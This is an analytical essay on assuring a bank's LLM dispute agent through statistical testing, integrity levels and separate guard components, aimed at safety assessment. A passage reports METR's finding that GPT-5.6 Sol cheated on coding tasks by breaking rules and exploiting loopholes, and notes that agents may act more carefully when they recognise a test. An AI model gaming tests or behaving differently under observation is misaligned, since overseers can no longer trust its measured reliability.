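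For the bank, one record might show that the agent refused all 300 requests above the limit, and include the hash of the prompt tested. Editing one word of the prompt would change the hash, so the old record would no longer match the prompt. The release software would then rerun the tests, rebuild the safety case from the new records, and block the release if any result fell short of the bank's policy. Zhao demonstrated this kind of blocking with a prototype in a case study of a system that answers questions from retrieved documents.

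This approach would prevent a common failure, in which a team relies on test results for a version it has since changed. However, the bank cannot hash weights it does not hold. For a hosted model, it would have to trust the supplier's version label and perhaps run fixed test cases daily to detect changes. Those tests might miss a change that affects only rare requests.

Combining the records is also difficult. Zhao describes two models that vote on an answer, with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6, and suggests that a conservative rule might assign the pair the lower score. But if each score is the share of attacked inputs that the model gets right, and the pair succeeds only when both models are right, the lower score can be too high for the pair. The first model fails on 20 percent of inputs and the second on 40 percent, so if they fail on different inputs, the pair succeeds on only 40 percent.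 The same problem would arise if the bank combined separate results for its prompt, tools and model without testing the whole agent.

Zhao's framework also replaces human approval of each change with an automatic decision. That is reasonable when the bank raises the refund limit from $200 to $250, within a range it has already tested. A new model is different because the existing tests reflect what earlier models got wrong. Before the bank lets software approve the new model, someone should consider what it might do that the old one never did, and add tests for that.

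## Whether randomly failing agents undo the case for process-based levels

Flight control software may run for decades before anyone sees it fail. The bank could give its dispute agent a few thousand cases in the morning and, if the agent is an ordinary one, find some mistakes by the afternoon. This difference suggests an argument against applying integrity levels to agents at all:

1. Integrity levels grade the development process because critical software fails too rarely for testers to measure.
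2. Agents fail often, and they can behave differently on identical inputs.
3. Testers can therefore estimate an agent's failure rate by sampling, much as engineers do for relays.
4. Measurement should therefore replace process as the reason to trust an agent.

If this is right, the bank should spend its money on test cases and scoring, and the older standards have little to teach it.

### Slow systems that testers can run quickly

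Butler and Finelli themselves allowed an exception to their conclusion that testing cannot establish very low failure rates. Suppose a system receives K inputs an hour in service, must survive a mission of t hours with a failure probability of at most P, and takes R hours to test on one input. A system that only just meets this target fails on about one input in Kt/P, so the average testing time before the first failure is

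R × K × t ÷ P

The table uses their target of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission and assumes that each test takes a tenth of a second.

| Inputs in service | Average testing time before the first failure |
|---|---|
| 10 a second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 a minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 an hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 a day | 1.32 years |
| 1 a month | 16 days |

A system that receives one input a month will rarely receive one during a ten-hour mission, so it can fail on one input in about 14 million and still meet the target. Running 14 million tests at this speed takes 16 days, but that is only the average wait for one failure at that rate. By the 3/n bound, showing with 95 percent confidence that the system meets the target would take about 48 days of testing without a failure, which is still practical.

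Butler and Finelli thought the figures were optimistic. Slow systems usually need longer to process each input, and testers also have to decide whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than running the program. Butler and Finelli did not pursue the exception because their paper was about real-time systems, which slow systems usually are not.

The bank's agent handles about seven cases a minute, so it is not slow as a whole. But its function that stops thieves from changing contact details has to act only about 20 times a day. Each test might take a minute instead of a tenth of a second, but the bank could run 1,000 copies of the agent at once. The exception therefore gives some support to the argument for measurement.

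### What "random" means

The comparison with relays is less convincing. People call a failure random for several reasons, and they call for different remedies.

| Why nobody can predict the failure | Example | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| A part degrades | A relay in the bank's data center wears out | A new relay of the same model |
| Nobody knows when the triggering input will arrive | A dispute in yen reaches a refund tool that reads yen as dollars | A change to the tool |
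| The agent varies from run to run | The agent approves the same $500 refund on two runs out of five | A change to the model, its settings, the prompt or the tools |

Under the standards, a failure is random only if it results from physical degradation. Butler and Finelli regarded ordinary software as random only because its inputs arrive unpredictably. Agents add another source of uncertainty because their behavior varies from run to run.

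An agent's variation counts as systematic under the ISO 26262 definition that Khlaaf quotes, since moving the agent to an identical new server would not stop it. Part of the variation is deliberate, because models usually choose each word at random, favouring likelier words, and a setting called temperature controls how often they choose less likely ones. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, set the temperature to zero wherever suppliers allowed it, and agents still gave different results on repeated runs. Likely causes include rounding in the arithmetic and the way a busy server groups requests, which are also features of the design.

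In 2023, Khlaaf concluded that treating software failures as random is technically infeasible and does not help uncover the design problems behind them. She thought the non-deterministic behavior of machine-learning models made hardware techniques even less suitable. Her claim about feasibility is too strong for an agent that pays one refund in 100 wrongly, because the bank can count the wrong refunds. Her point about design problems holds up better. If ten wrong refunds a day all come from disputes in yen, one correction to the tool would stop them, but a team that watched only the total might never look for the cause.

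Short argues that every failure is systematic from one point of view and random from another. A relay's failure has physical causes, so someone who knew the relay's exact circumstances could predict it entirely. An operator who doesn't know about a design fault can't tell when it will cause trouble, so the resulting failure looks random to them. Short thinks the two kinds of failure really differ in how well engineers can predict their probability and in the defenses engineers use against them.

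The classification affects what assessors count. Short quotes EN 50126, a railway standard under which assessors count only random failures when comparing equipment with a numerical target. An assessor who applied that rule to the bank's agent would count broken disks and leave out every wrong refund. Short objects that equipment misses its target if systematic failures alone exceed the permitted rate, even if the calculated rate meets the target. That objection is decisive for the bank because the calculated rate would omit nearly all of the agent's failures.

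### Treating a learned model's errors as random

In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) analyzes a neural network's errors with the kind of calculation that aviation normally reserves for hardware. The network is part of a system that warns taxiing pilots when they approach a "No Entry" sign. The network examines 12 camera images, and the system confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six. The safety assessment allows the system to miss a sign on one taxi operation in 5,000.

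The network is deterministic, so if it misses the sign in an image once, it will always miss the sign in that image. Pai nevertheless treats the 12 images as independent trials with the same chance of a miss. If the network misses the sign in one image in ten, the chance of seven or more misses out of 12 is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the limit.

The images show the same sign a moment apart, so if mud hides the sign in one image, it probably hides it in the others. In the extreme case, where the network misses the sign in all 12 images or in none, the system would miss one sign in ten, which is 500 times the limit. Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent and uses the calculation only to set requirements. Testers then have to check that the finished system meets those requirements on realistic sequences of images. A missed sign is also a minor failure in this example, because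 the pilots' own lookout remains the main protection.

Pai defines the network's failure probability as the total probability of the inputs it gets wrong. An agent needs one more factor:

p = Σ Pr(x) × q(x)

Here Pr(x) is the chance that the next case is x, and q(x) is the chance that the agent fails on x in any one run. For a deterministic program, q(x) is always 0 or 1, but for an agent it can be anything in between. A tester who draws new cases at random and runs each one once is estimating the failure rate p for either kind of system. The agent's variability therefore does not make its failure rate easier to measure. A high failure rate does help the tester, but a deterministic program can have one too.

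Variability does affect which defenses work. Suppose two agents each pay one refund in 100 wrongly. A consistent agent always fails on the same 1 percent of cases, while an erratic agent has a 1 percent chance of failing on any given case. The bank runs each case twice and sends it to a clerk if the results differ. If the two runs are independent, the erratic agent makes a wrong payment about once in 10,000 cases. The consistent agent still makes one in 100, because its two runs agree on the wrong answer. Duplication therefore helps with the erratic agent, as it does with hardware that fails randomly, but not with the consistent agent, which fails like conventional software.

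Rabanser and colleagues measure where an agent lies between these extremes. They run each task several times and score it as (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if the agent succeeds on all five runs or on none, 0.36 if it succeeds on four, and 0.04 if it succeeds on three. An agent that always solves the same six tasks out of ten and always fails the other four scores 1 for consistency, although it is right only 60 percent of the time.

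### How often agents fail

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve web browsing, files and multi-step reasoning. In τ-bench, an agent handles customer service for an airline, issuing refunds and changing bookings, which is similar to the work of the bank's agent. The researchers used twelve metrics to measure four properties: consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, how well the agent's stated confidence predicted success, and safety, meaning how often and how badly it broke rules.

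Overall reliability, which excludes safety, improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Every model had low outcome consistency, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones on this measure. Most models performed well when the researchers made tools fail with 20 percent probability, but many did worse when an instruction was reworded without changing its meaning. Recent models broke far fewer rules on τ-bench. Serious violations were rare, and wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation for every model.

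This supports the claim that agents fail often and vary. It also shows that a benchmark of ordinary size can establish little about rare failures. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors, including wrong answer keys, in the other 24. Running each task five times gives 130 runs. Even if an agent passed all 130, the result would support only the claim that it fails less than 2.3 percent of the time, and only if the five runs of each task counted as independent trials. An agent that fails on one run in 100 would pass all five runs of a task about 95 percent of the time.

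Their safety score also treats some very different agents as equal. The score is the share of tasks with a violation multiplied by the average severity of those violations, with weights of 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. An agent that makes small overpayments in 4 percent of cases gets the same score as one that empties accounts in 1 percent. The researchers keep safety out of their overall average because averaging can hide rare disasters, but the safety score has the same problem.

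### What clean trials can show about the card-dispute agent

Suppose the bank tests its agent on 3,000 typical cases and finds no failures. It can then claim with 95 percent confidence that the agent fails on fewer than one case in 1,000. At 10,000 cases a day, there could still be up to ten failures a day.

If each bad case is a $20 overpayment, ten a day cost the bank $200, which it might accept. If each is an emptied account, about 3,650 customers a year could lose their savings. The same test result could therefore be good enough to release the agent for refunds but not for contact details.

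The older levels demand far more. Even SIL 1 requires fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour. The bank handles about 417 cases an hour. If any failed case could be dangerous, the agent may fail on no more than this share of them:

10⁻⁵ ÷ 417 ≈ 2.4 × 10⁻⁸

Showing that would take about 125 million clean trials, which is as many cases as the bank handles in 34 years.

Most failed cases are not dangerous, so the bank learns more by assessing each function separately. Thieves make about 20 attempts a day to change contact details, or 0.83 an hour. Under the same ceiling, the agent can fail on at most 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ of those attempts, and 250,000 clean trials would be enough to show this with 95 percent confidence. The table shows what different numbers of clean trials can establish at that confidence level. The third column applies only if the trials are ordinary cases, and the fourth only if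 they are attempted thefts.

| Clean trials | Upper limit on failures per trial | Bad cases still possible, at 10,000 cases a day | Thefts still possible, at 20 attempts a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100 a day | One every 5 days |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 a day | One every 50 days |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 a day | One every 500 days |
| 250,000 | 1 in 83,000 | One every 8 days | One every 11 years |
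| 125 million | 1 in 42 million | One every 11 years | One every 5,700 years |

Realistic test cases are harder to get than computing time. The bank sees about 7,300 attempted thefts a year, so someone would have to invent most of the 250,000 thefts to be simulated. If each test takes a minute and the bank runs 1,000 copies of the agent, 250,000 simulated thefts would take about four hours and 125 million cases about 87 days.

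Measurement is therefore much more useful for rejecting an agent for a dangerous job than for approving one. An agent that lets one thief in 100 through will probably do so at least once in 300 simulated attempts, so the bank can reject it within minutes. If developers then improve the agent until it lets through only one thief in 100,000, the bank would need 300,000 trials without a failure to confirm the improvement. An agent whose dangerous failures are easy to measure is usually too dangerous to use, and making it safer brings back the difficulty that Butler and Finelli described.

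Testers can run fewer trials if they concentrate on dangerous conditions. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, recommend accelerated tests, in which testers introduce malicious content, corrupted memory or failing tools, because random testing may seldom reach the conditions that carry most of the risk. The simulated thefts are accelerated tests. Testers use them to estimate how often the agent fails when a thief writes, and take the number of thieves from the bank's fraud records.

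The calculation depends on knowing which conditions are dangerous. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, object that accelerated testing works only when engineers understand why a product fails, which they seldom do for neural networks. If thieves discover a trick that the bank's testers never considered, the simulated attempts will not include it. Fraud records are also incomplete. Pan and colleagues warn that a count of incidents can be turned into a rate only if someone has recorded the exposure. A bank that knows about nine successful thefts may not know how many attempts failed.

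### Representative cases

The sums are valid only if the trials resemble what the agent will meet in use. Goldman and Tsotsos, who write about image recognition, show why a large test set does not make up for a biased choice of cases. Let N be the number of cases the agent could meet and n the number in the test set. Let σ² be the variance of the results across all cases, and ρ the correlation between a case being in the test set and the agent handling it correctly. The squared error of the measured success rate is then about

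ρ² × (N − n)/n × σ²

In a random sample, ρ differs from zero only by chance and is tiny when N is large. When people choose the cases, ρ can be much larger. Suppose the bank handles 3.65 million cases a year and its staff pick 100,000 of them for testing, slightly favoring cases the agent handles well, so that ρ is 0.01. The test would then give about as much information as 280 cases drawn at random. If the agent fails on 1 percent of all cases, the measured failure rate would be about 0.4 percent.

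Nobody can calculate ρ from the test set alone, so the bank would not know its result was wrong. Goldman and Tsotsos cite a survey of 250,000 people that was no more accurate than a random sample of ten. They conclude that collecting more images cannot correct a biased test set, because even a billion images are a tiny fraction of those a camera could take.

The bank can draw a random sample more easily than most makers of image datasets because it has a record of every case. Goldman and Tsotsos accept that all the X-rays taken at one hospital over a year can serve as a random sample for that hospital, as long as its X-rays do not change much from year to year. The bank could likewise draw at random from last year's disputes. It could not assume that the result holds for another bank, or for its own customers once it starts serving a new country.

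Old cases also record only customers' replies to what a clerk wrote. If the agent asks a different question, the log won't contain an answer, so the testers need a simulated customer. This matters even more when the customer is a thief, because a thief who is refused will try another story.

Even a representative sample can give a misleading average error rate. In an example from Goldman and Tsotsos, a model with a 1 percent error rate is correct for everyone in a group that makes up 99 percent of the population and wrong for everyone else. The bank's agent could fail every customer who writes in one uncommon language and still look reliable overall.

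### Independent trials

The 3/n bound requires independent trials, and repeated runs of the same case may not be independent. Suppose the bank runs 100 cases 30 times each and all 3,000 runs succeed. If failures depend entirely on the run, as with the erratic agent, the result supports an upper limit of 0.1 percent on the failure rate. If they depend entirely on the case, as with the consistent agent, the bank has only 100 trials and the limit is 3 percent. The correct limit is probably between the two, and the bank would have to measure the agent's consistency to find it. The bank can avoid the problem by drawing 3,000 different cases and running each once.

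Failures in service may also come in clusters. A thief who finds a message that works will send it again, and may sell it to others. An agent that fails on one attempt in 1,000 on average might stop every thief for months and then let 20 through in a day.

Pan and colleagues show how clustering can mislead an analyst who assumes independence. They studied 479 occasions on which self-driving cars from four companies left autonomous mode during road tests in California. The rate per mile for Waymo's cars seemed to fall by about 2 percent a month, but the monthly counts varied about twice as much as a model of independent events predicted. After allowing for this extra variation, they could not distinguish the apparent improvement from no change. The bank could make the same mistake by treating a quiet month as evidence that the agent had improved.

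### A trustworthy judge of success

A person or a program has to judge whether each trial succeeded. If the judge notices only a share s of failures, n trials without a reported failure support an upper limit of about 3/(sn) on the failure rate. If the judge misses half of all failures, the limit from 3,000 such trials therefore doubles, from ten bad cases a day to 20. To measure s, the bank has to give the judge cases it already knows to be failures.

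False alarms become a burden in large tests. Over 125 million trials, a judge that wrongly flagged one good case in 10,000 would produce 12,500 false reports for people to check. If they started dismissing reports unread, they might miss a real theft.

Rabanser and colleagues used a language model to judge violations and list this as a limitation. It is a particular risk if the judge and the agent use the same model. Pan and colleagues report experiments in which agents built on one model tended to fail together, so multiplying their separate failure rates would not give the rate at which they fail together. A forged letter that deceives the bank's agent may also deceive the judge, and the test would then record a success.

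The definition of failure also affects the count. Suppose the agent refuses a thief only because the thief misspelled the customer's name. The customer is safe, but the agent never asked for confirmation, and a thief who spells the name correctly may succeed. Pan and colleagues would count this as a failure of reasoning even though the result was right. If the agent instead recognized that it lacked the information to decide and passed the case to a person, they would count that as a success. A judge that looks only at whether the agent resolved the case could get both wrong.

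### An agent that behaves in tests as it does in use

An agent may also find a way to pass a test without doing the work. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran into this problem in June 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's 50 percent time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. METR measures task length by how long people take, and eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) stresses that the time horizon does not measure how long the model can keep running.

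Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the test had more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6, such as breaking the rules or exploiting loopholes, than by any other public model it had tested with the same surrounding software. The estimate depended mostly on how METR scored the attempts to cheat. The table gives the figures that R&D World reported.

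| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours |

Discarding the attempts removed the data for several long tasks, which is one reason the interval is so wide. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

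A time horizon measures capability, so these figures are not failure rates. The tasks also have little in common with card disputes, but the bank could face the same problem. Suppose its tests mark a case as resolved when the simulated customer stops complaining, and 950 of 1,000 cases pass. Reviewers find that in 150 of the passing cases, the agent had paid an undeserved refund to end the complaint. The failure rate is 5 percent if the bank counts the 150 as successes, about 6 percent if it discards them, and 20 percent if it counts them as failures. Running another 100,000 cases would make each figure more precise but would not show which one to use.

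For wrong refunds, the answer is obvious once someone notices them. Cheating that no reviewer detects is a worse problem because the results count it as success. An agent might also recognize a test from details such as invented names or a customer who never gets tired, and behave more carefully than it would in service.

The bank can reduce this risk by giving the agent live cases while clerks still make the decisions. The software would record the action the agent proposes without carrying it out, and reviewers would later compare it with what the clerk did. The cases would be representative and would contain none of the giveaways of a simulation. The bank would soon have 3,000 ordinary cases, but it would see only 20 attempted thefts a day, and the clerks would miss some of those.

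### Why measurement still depends on process

The older standards already require much of the work that makes a measurement valid. Reviewers cannot score a refund until someone has written down what a correct refund is. They cannot combine results from Monday and Friday unless version control shows that the agent did not change in between. The judge should be independent of the agent's developers for the same reason that DO-178C separates checkers from authors.

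Independence matters for outside evaluators too. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its report because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. An assessor relying on the report would want to know about this arrangement, although it does not show that anyone changed the findings, and METR did publish an unflattering result.

Measuring an agent's failure rate also cannot fully replace process, because a review can catch a wrong requirement that tests derived from it would miss. If the bank's policy mistakenly allows a customer to confirm a new phone number through the new phone, an agent that follows the policy will have a failure rate of zero against the written requirement and still let in every thief who supplies a new number.

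For refunds, the bank can still rely mainly on measurement. If reviewers check 3,000 randomly chosen refunds each month and find three wrong, the bank knows that the error rate is roughly one in 1,000 and can estimate the cost. It could then reasonably skip some reviews of the prompt that a strict process would require, because it would soon notice any resulting harm. It cannot do the same for contact details, because 3,000 trials without a failure would not rule out about seven emptied accounts a year, and by the time the bank noticed even one failure in service, a customer would have lost her savings.

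## Placing the level on a guard instead of the agent

Testing cannot show that the bank's agent will almost never give a thief control of an account, and nobody can inspect the model the way engineers inspect code. The bank could instead assume the agent will sometimes propose the wrong action, and build a guard, a separate component that checks each proposed action and can block it. The guard would then need the high integrity level, and the agent could have a lower one.

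### Safe AI and safe use of AI

*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes two ways to assure a system that contains a learned model. Under the "trustworthiness" approach, developers train, test and restrict the model until they can claim some confidence in its behavior. Under the "dependability" approach, they claim confidence only in components they understand almost completely. Nobody understands a large model that well, so developers treat it as untrusted and rely on better-understood components to check it. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer the dependability approach but see a spectrum between the two.

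In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) borrow the terms "safe AI" and "safe use of AI" from Winther and Fredriksen. As AI takes over more of a system, developers tend to focus more on making the model itself safe. Bloomfield and Rushby think they should shift their effort toward safe use instead. A language model has a huge number of defects, each rare, so further training or a better prompt will always miss some.

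The assessment starts from the system's purpose. Because the dispute agent has a specific job, the bank can list the harms the agent could do, estimate how serious they are, and work out how dependable the whole system must be. The bank then decides which components must provide that dependability.

They admit that the approach is hardest to apply to general-purpose agents, such as an assistant that writes software, answers letters and books travel, where "it is not easy to specify correctness, nor to check for it". The agent may also cause harm by doing something well, such as finding weaknesses in computer systems, and a guard that looks for mistakes would not stop it. The bank's agent is an easier case because its tools are few and narrow, but it still has to interpret whatever customers write.

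### The agent as control system, the guard as safety function

IEC 61508 already divides a plant this way. In the chemical reactor example, the SIL belongs to the shutdown function, not to the control system that runs the process. Engineers need to know how often the control system lets the pressure rise, but they don't have to show that it almost never does. The agent corresponds to the control system and the guard to the shutdown function. ISO 26262 allows a similar division when developers split ASIL D into D and QM.

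Bloomfield and Rushby describe nuclear plants that have a limitation system between the control system, which runs the plant, and the shutdown system. The limitation system brings the plant back within safe bounds while it keeps operating. The plant relies on the shutdown system alone to meet its safety goals, but the limitation system is still worth having because it almost certainly reduces the number of emergency shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive.

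The bank could copy this arrangement for contact details. A second model would read each request and pass doubtful ones to a clerk. The tool's code would hold every new phone number until the account holder confirmed it through the old one, and the bank would rely on this hold for safety. The second model would spare many account holders confirmation requests triggered by thieves.

Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a guard is most useful where a result is hard to produce but easier to check. Operators can judge the state of a reactor core from a few measurements of flow, temperature, pressure and nuclear activity, without knowing in detail what is happening inside. The bank needs similarly simple signs that a case has gone wrong.

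### What ordinary software can check

Ordinary software can answer the first four questions in the table from the bank's own records, but the last two need judgment.

| Question about a proposed action | What the guard needs to know | Ordinary software? |
|---|---|---|
| Is the refund within the limit? | The amount, and earlier payments in the same dispute | Yes |
| Does the money go back to the card that made the payment? | The original payment record | Yes |
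| Is the agent acting unusually often? | A count of its recent actions | Yes |
| Has the account holder confirmed the new number? | A reply through the old phone | Yes |
| Did the shop really fail to deliver? | Letters, photographs and the shop's reply | No |
| Is someone deceiving the customer? | What the customer believes, and why | No |

The check on the rate of actions works even when nobody can tell which action is wrong. Suppose refunds normally total $100,000 a day and the guard stops them at $150,000. The fault that paid $200 in all 10,000 cases would then cost at most $150,000 instead of $2 million.

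Such checks don't help when a fraudster has deceived a customer into making a genuine request. The amount, the payee and the number of actions may all be normal. In a similar example from Bloomfield and Rushby, a model rewrites a text for someone, and the guard may be unable to distinguish a non-native speaker who wants better English from a student committing plagiarism.

Sometimes the bank can redesign the task so that ordinary software can check it. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a driverless shuttle bus could run on its own track, where it would not need AI to recognize other traffic. Likewise, because software cannot determine whether the person writing is the account holder, the bank can use it to check whether the old phone confirmed the change. This check is only a proxy for identity, and it fails if a thief has the old phone.

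The guard also needs its own source of information. In a self-driving car, a guard may check each planned movement against a map of nearby objects, but if the car's perception software misses a pedestrian, the pedestrian won't be on the map. The bank's payee check should therefore read the original payment record, not the agent's summary of it.

### The arithmetic of a guard

Suppose the agent proposes something dangerous in 1 percent of cases, or 100 times a day, and the guard misses one dangerous proposal in 1,000. The chance that a case ends badly is

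0.01 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁵

At 10,000 cases a day, a rate of one bad case in 100,000 means one every ten days. Neither component is extraordinary, but together they seem to achieve a rate that neither could achieve alone.

Now suppose there is one kind of dangerous proposal that the guard never recognizes. If this kind makes up a share b of the dangerous proposals, and the guard misses a share m of the rest, the chance of a bad case is

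0.01 × [b + (1 − b) × m]

| Guard | Bad cases |
|---|---|
| None | 100 a day |
| Misses 1 in 1,000, no blind spot | 1 every ten days |
| Misses 1 in 1,000, blind to 1% | About 1 a day |
| Misses 1 in 1,000, blind to 5% | About 5 a day |
| Misses nothing else, blind to 5% | 5 a day |

A blind spot of 5 percent makes the result about 50 times worse. Improving the guard on the other 95 percent then barely helps, as the last row shows.

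A tester could overlook such a blind spot only if the test cases differed from the agent's real mistakes. A guard with this blind spot would miss about 150 of 3,000 dangerous proposals drawn at random from the agent's own work, and even a random sample of 60 would probably reveal it. But if testers invent the 3,000 proposals and none is of the kind the guard fails to recognize, the guard may well appear to miss only one in 1,000. The bank should therefore collect test cases from the agent and have people who cannot see the guard's verdicts decide which are dangerous.

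Even without a blind spot, this guard would not qualify for a SIL. One bad case in ten days is about 4 × 10⁻³ an hour, or roughly 400 times the maximum for SIL 1. To reach SIL 1, the guard could miss no more than about one dangerous proposal in 400,000, and showing that with 95 percent confidence would take about 1.25 million dangerous proposals without a miss. One processor core could test a refund limit written in code on that many cases in just over an hour, at the 320 cases a second that Ashmore reported. But to test a guard that has to recognize deception, someone would first have to produce more than a million realistic deceptions.

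The agent's error rate still matters. If a new version of the model makes dangerous proposals in 3 percent of cases instead of 1 percent, the number of bad cases triples even though the guard has not changed. The bank therefore has to keep measuring how often the agent needs stopping, just as the reactor's owner needs to know how often the pressure rises.

### Why independence matters

Multiplying the two rates assumes that the guard catches the agent's mistakes as reliably as it catches other dangerous proposals. But the cases that deceive the agent may also be the hardest for the guard. A forged letter that convinces the agent is more likely than an average forgery to convince a guard that reads it too.

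Engineers met this problem when they tried to make software more reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program and taking a vote among their outputs. Butler and Finelli accept that hardware components with separate housings and power supplies can fail more or less independently. But programming errors come from human reasoning, and Butler and Finelli found no good grounds for assuming that separate teams make unrelated reasoning errors.

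Assuming that the versions fail independently greatly changes the result. In one of their examples, three versions run once a second, and each fails on one input in a million. Under that assumption, the chance that at least two fail together during an hour is about 10⁻⁸. Without it, the chance could be anything from zero to about 10⁻².

When failures are rare, testing cannot establish whether two versions fail independently. Suppose each version has a 10⁻⁵ chance of failing in an hour. Independent versions would fail together about once in 10¹⁰ hours. If these versions really fail together once in 10⁷ hours, a hundred years of testing would probably not reveal a single joint failure. The testers might then conclude that the versions were independent, even though they fail together 1,000 times as often as independent versions would.

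Experiments in which failures were common enough to observe have found evidence against the assumption that different versions of a program fail independently. Butler and Finelli report that Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on an average of seven inputs in 10,000, and they failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 percent confidence level, and other experiments confirmed this result.

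Using different kinds of equipment does not guarantee a benefit either. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers. The car had detected her in some form for more than five seconds. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how the software that combined the sensor data kept changing its classification of her, for example from "vehicle" to "other" to "bicycle", and so never correctly predicted her path. Bloomfield and Rushby still think that diverse components usually make a system more reliable, but they object to claiming a particular amount of improvement. They call it naive to multiply two failure probabilities of 10⁻⁴ to get 10⁻⁸.

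A very simple guard can avoid the problem, because Rushby's argument about perfect software applies to it. Suppose the bank is 99 percent sure that its refund-limit code has no such fault, and that the agent proposes an excessive refund in 1 percent of cases. The chance that a given case ends in an excessive payment is then at most 1 percent of 1 percent, or 10⁻⁴, however much the two components' errors overlap. This number reflects the bank's uncertainty about the code, not the frequency of excessive payments. Most probably there will be none, but there is a 1 percent chance of a fault that could let through as many as 100 a day. The argument does not work for a guard built on a language model, since nobody would give such a guard a 99 percent chance of having no faults.

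### Three separately certified layers

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that no single guard can be enough, because the information needed to judge an action arrives at different times. It proposes three layers and illustrates them with a robot that a caregiver sends to check on residents in a care home.

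| Layer | When it decides | What it checks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Before the robot observes its surroundings | Whether the plan matches the request, the rules and ethical limits | Rejects a visit during rest hours |
| Operational | After observing, before acting | Whether present conditions are among those approved for the robot | Blocks a room where a clinical procedure is under way |
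| Functional | During the action | Whether movement stays within physical limits | Stops when a resident enters the corridor |

Each layer's contract consists of an assumption and a guarantee that holds with some probability. The guarantee of one layer supplies the assumption of the next. The probability that all three guarantees hold is the probability of the first, times that of the second given the first, times that of the third given the first two. With illustrative values of 0.95, 0.94 and 0.96, the result is about 0.86. This calculation does not assume independence, but someone has to estimate the second and third values from cases that passed the earlier layers.

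A failure in any one of these layers is enough to make the system unsafe, whereas the bank's earlier calculation had a bad outcome only if both the agent and the guard failed. In the paper's example, the three layers hold with probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92, so the probability that the whole system is safe is at least 0.77. If the middle layer's probability falls to 0.75, that minimum falls to 0.62, and raising the other two to 0.99 brings it back only to 0.73.

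If three layers must all work and each fails on 5 percent of cases, the system fails on 15 percent when the layers fail on different cases, but on only 5 percent when they fail on the same ones. Overlap has the opposite effect for an agent and its guard, which do worst when they fail on the same cases because the guard then misses the agent's failures.

One of the paper's formulas is wrong. It is supposed to give a higher guaranteed minimum by adding the chance that each pair of layers fails together, but it leaves out the correction for all three failing together, so it gives a maximum instead. In the paper's example it gives 0.830, above the exact value of 0.826 from the same inputs. The main calculation does not depend on this formula.

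The proof that three layers are necessary is also narrower than the title suggests. Bensalem and colleagues allow that one component could make all three checks in turn, but count it as three layers with hidden boundaries. Their argument supports making the boundaries visible so that assessors can test each check separately, which is good advice. The third layer suits a robot better than a bank, since a refund has no physical path to check. A bank's layers might check the request against policy, then against the current state of the account, and then against the running totals.

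A more serious difficulty for the bank is that the first layer's guarantee applies only if an authorized user made the request. The layer is also supposed to check that person's permissions, but before the bank changes a phone number, it needs to find out whether the request came from a thief.

Bensalem and colleagues identify several other problems that nobody has solved:

- Standard statistical methods assume independent trials, but each step an agent takes depends on the steps before it.
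- Conditions in service drift away from those under which assessors certified the layers, and a replacement model requires new estimates for every layer.
- Layers built on the same model may fail together. Using different models helps only partly, because leading models share much of their training data and all the layers examine the same plan.
- When agents exchange messages, one can mislead another although no single instruction looks harmful. A further layer would have to trace each instruction back to a verified person.

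They offer the formulas as a target for certification and do not claim that anyone could certify a system with them today.

### Guards that need judgment

If the bank wants a guard to recognize deception, that guard will probably also contain a model. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this, but require such checkers to be diverse and "demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor". Demonstrating that reliability involves all the same difficulties as measuring an agent, including choosing representative cases and a trustworthy judge.

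Published results vary with the task. Bensalem and colleagues cite AgentSpec, which enforces rules on agents while they run. It prevented every hazardous action in experiments with embodied agents, such as robots, and prevented unsafe actions in over 90 percent of cases with coding agents. A guard that missed one dangerous proposal in ten would let through ten a day at the bank. They also cite Agent-C, which kept agents within all its rules on retail and airline benchmarks, and VeriGuard, which cut the success rate of attacks to nearly zero. But all three systems enforce explicit rules, and the bank cannot write such a rule for deception.

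Bensalem and colleagues cite a less encouraging test for judgments that a model has to make. Leading language models failed to recognize 12 percent of requests outside their assigned role, and 71 percent of disguised ones. Later models may do better, and the bank's guard would have a narrower task, but the bank would need to test the guard before assuming a rate of one miss in 1,000.

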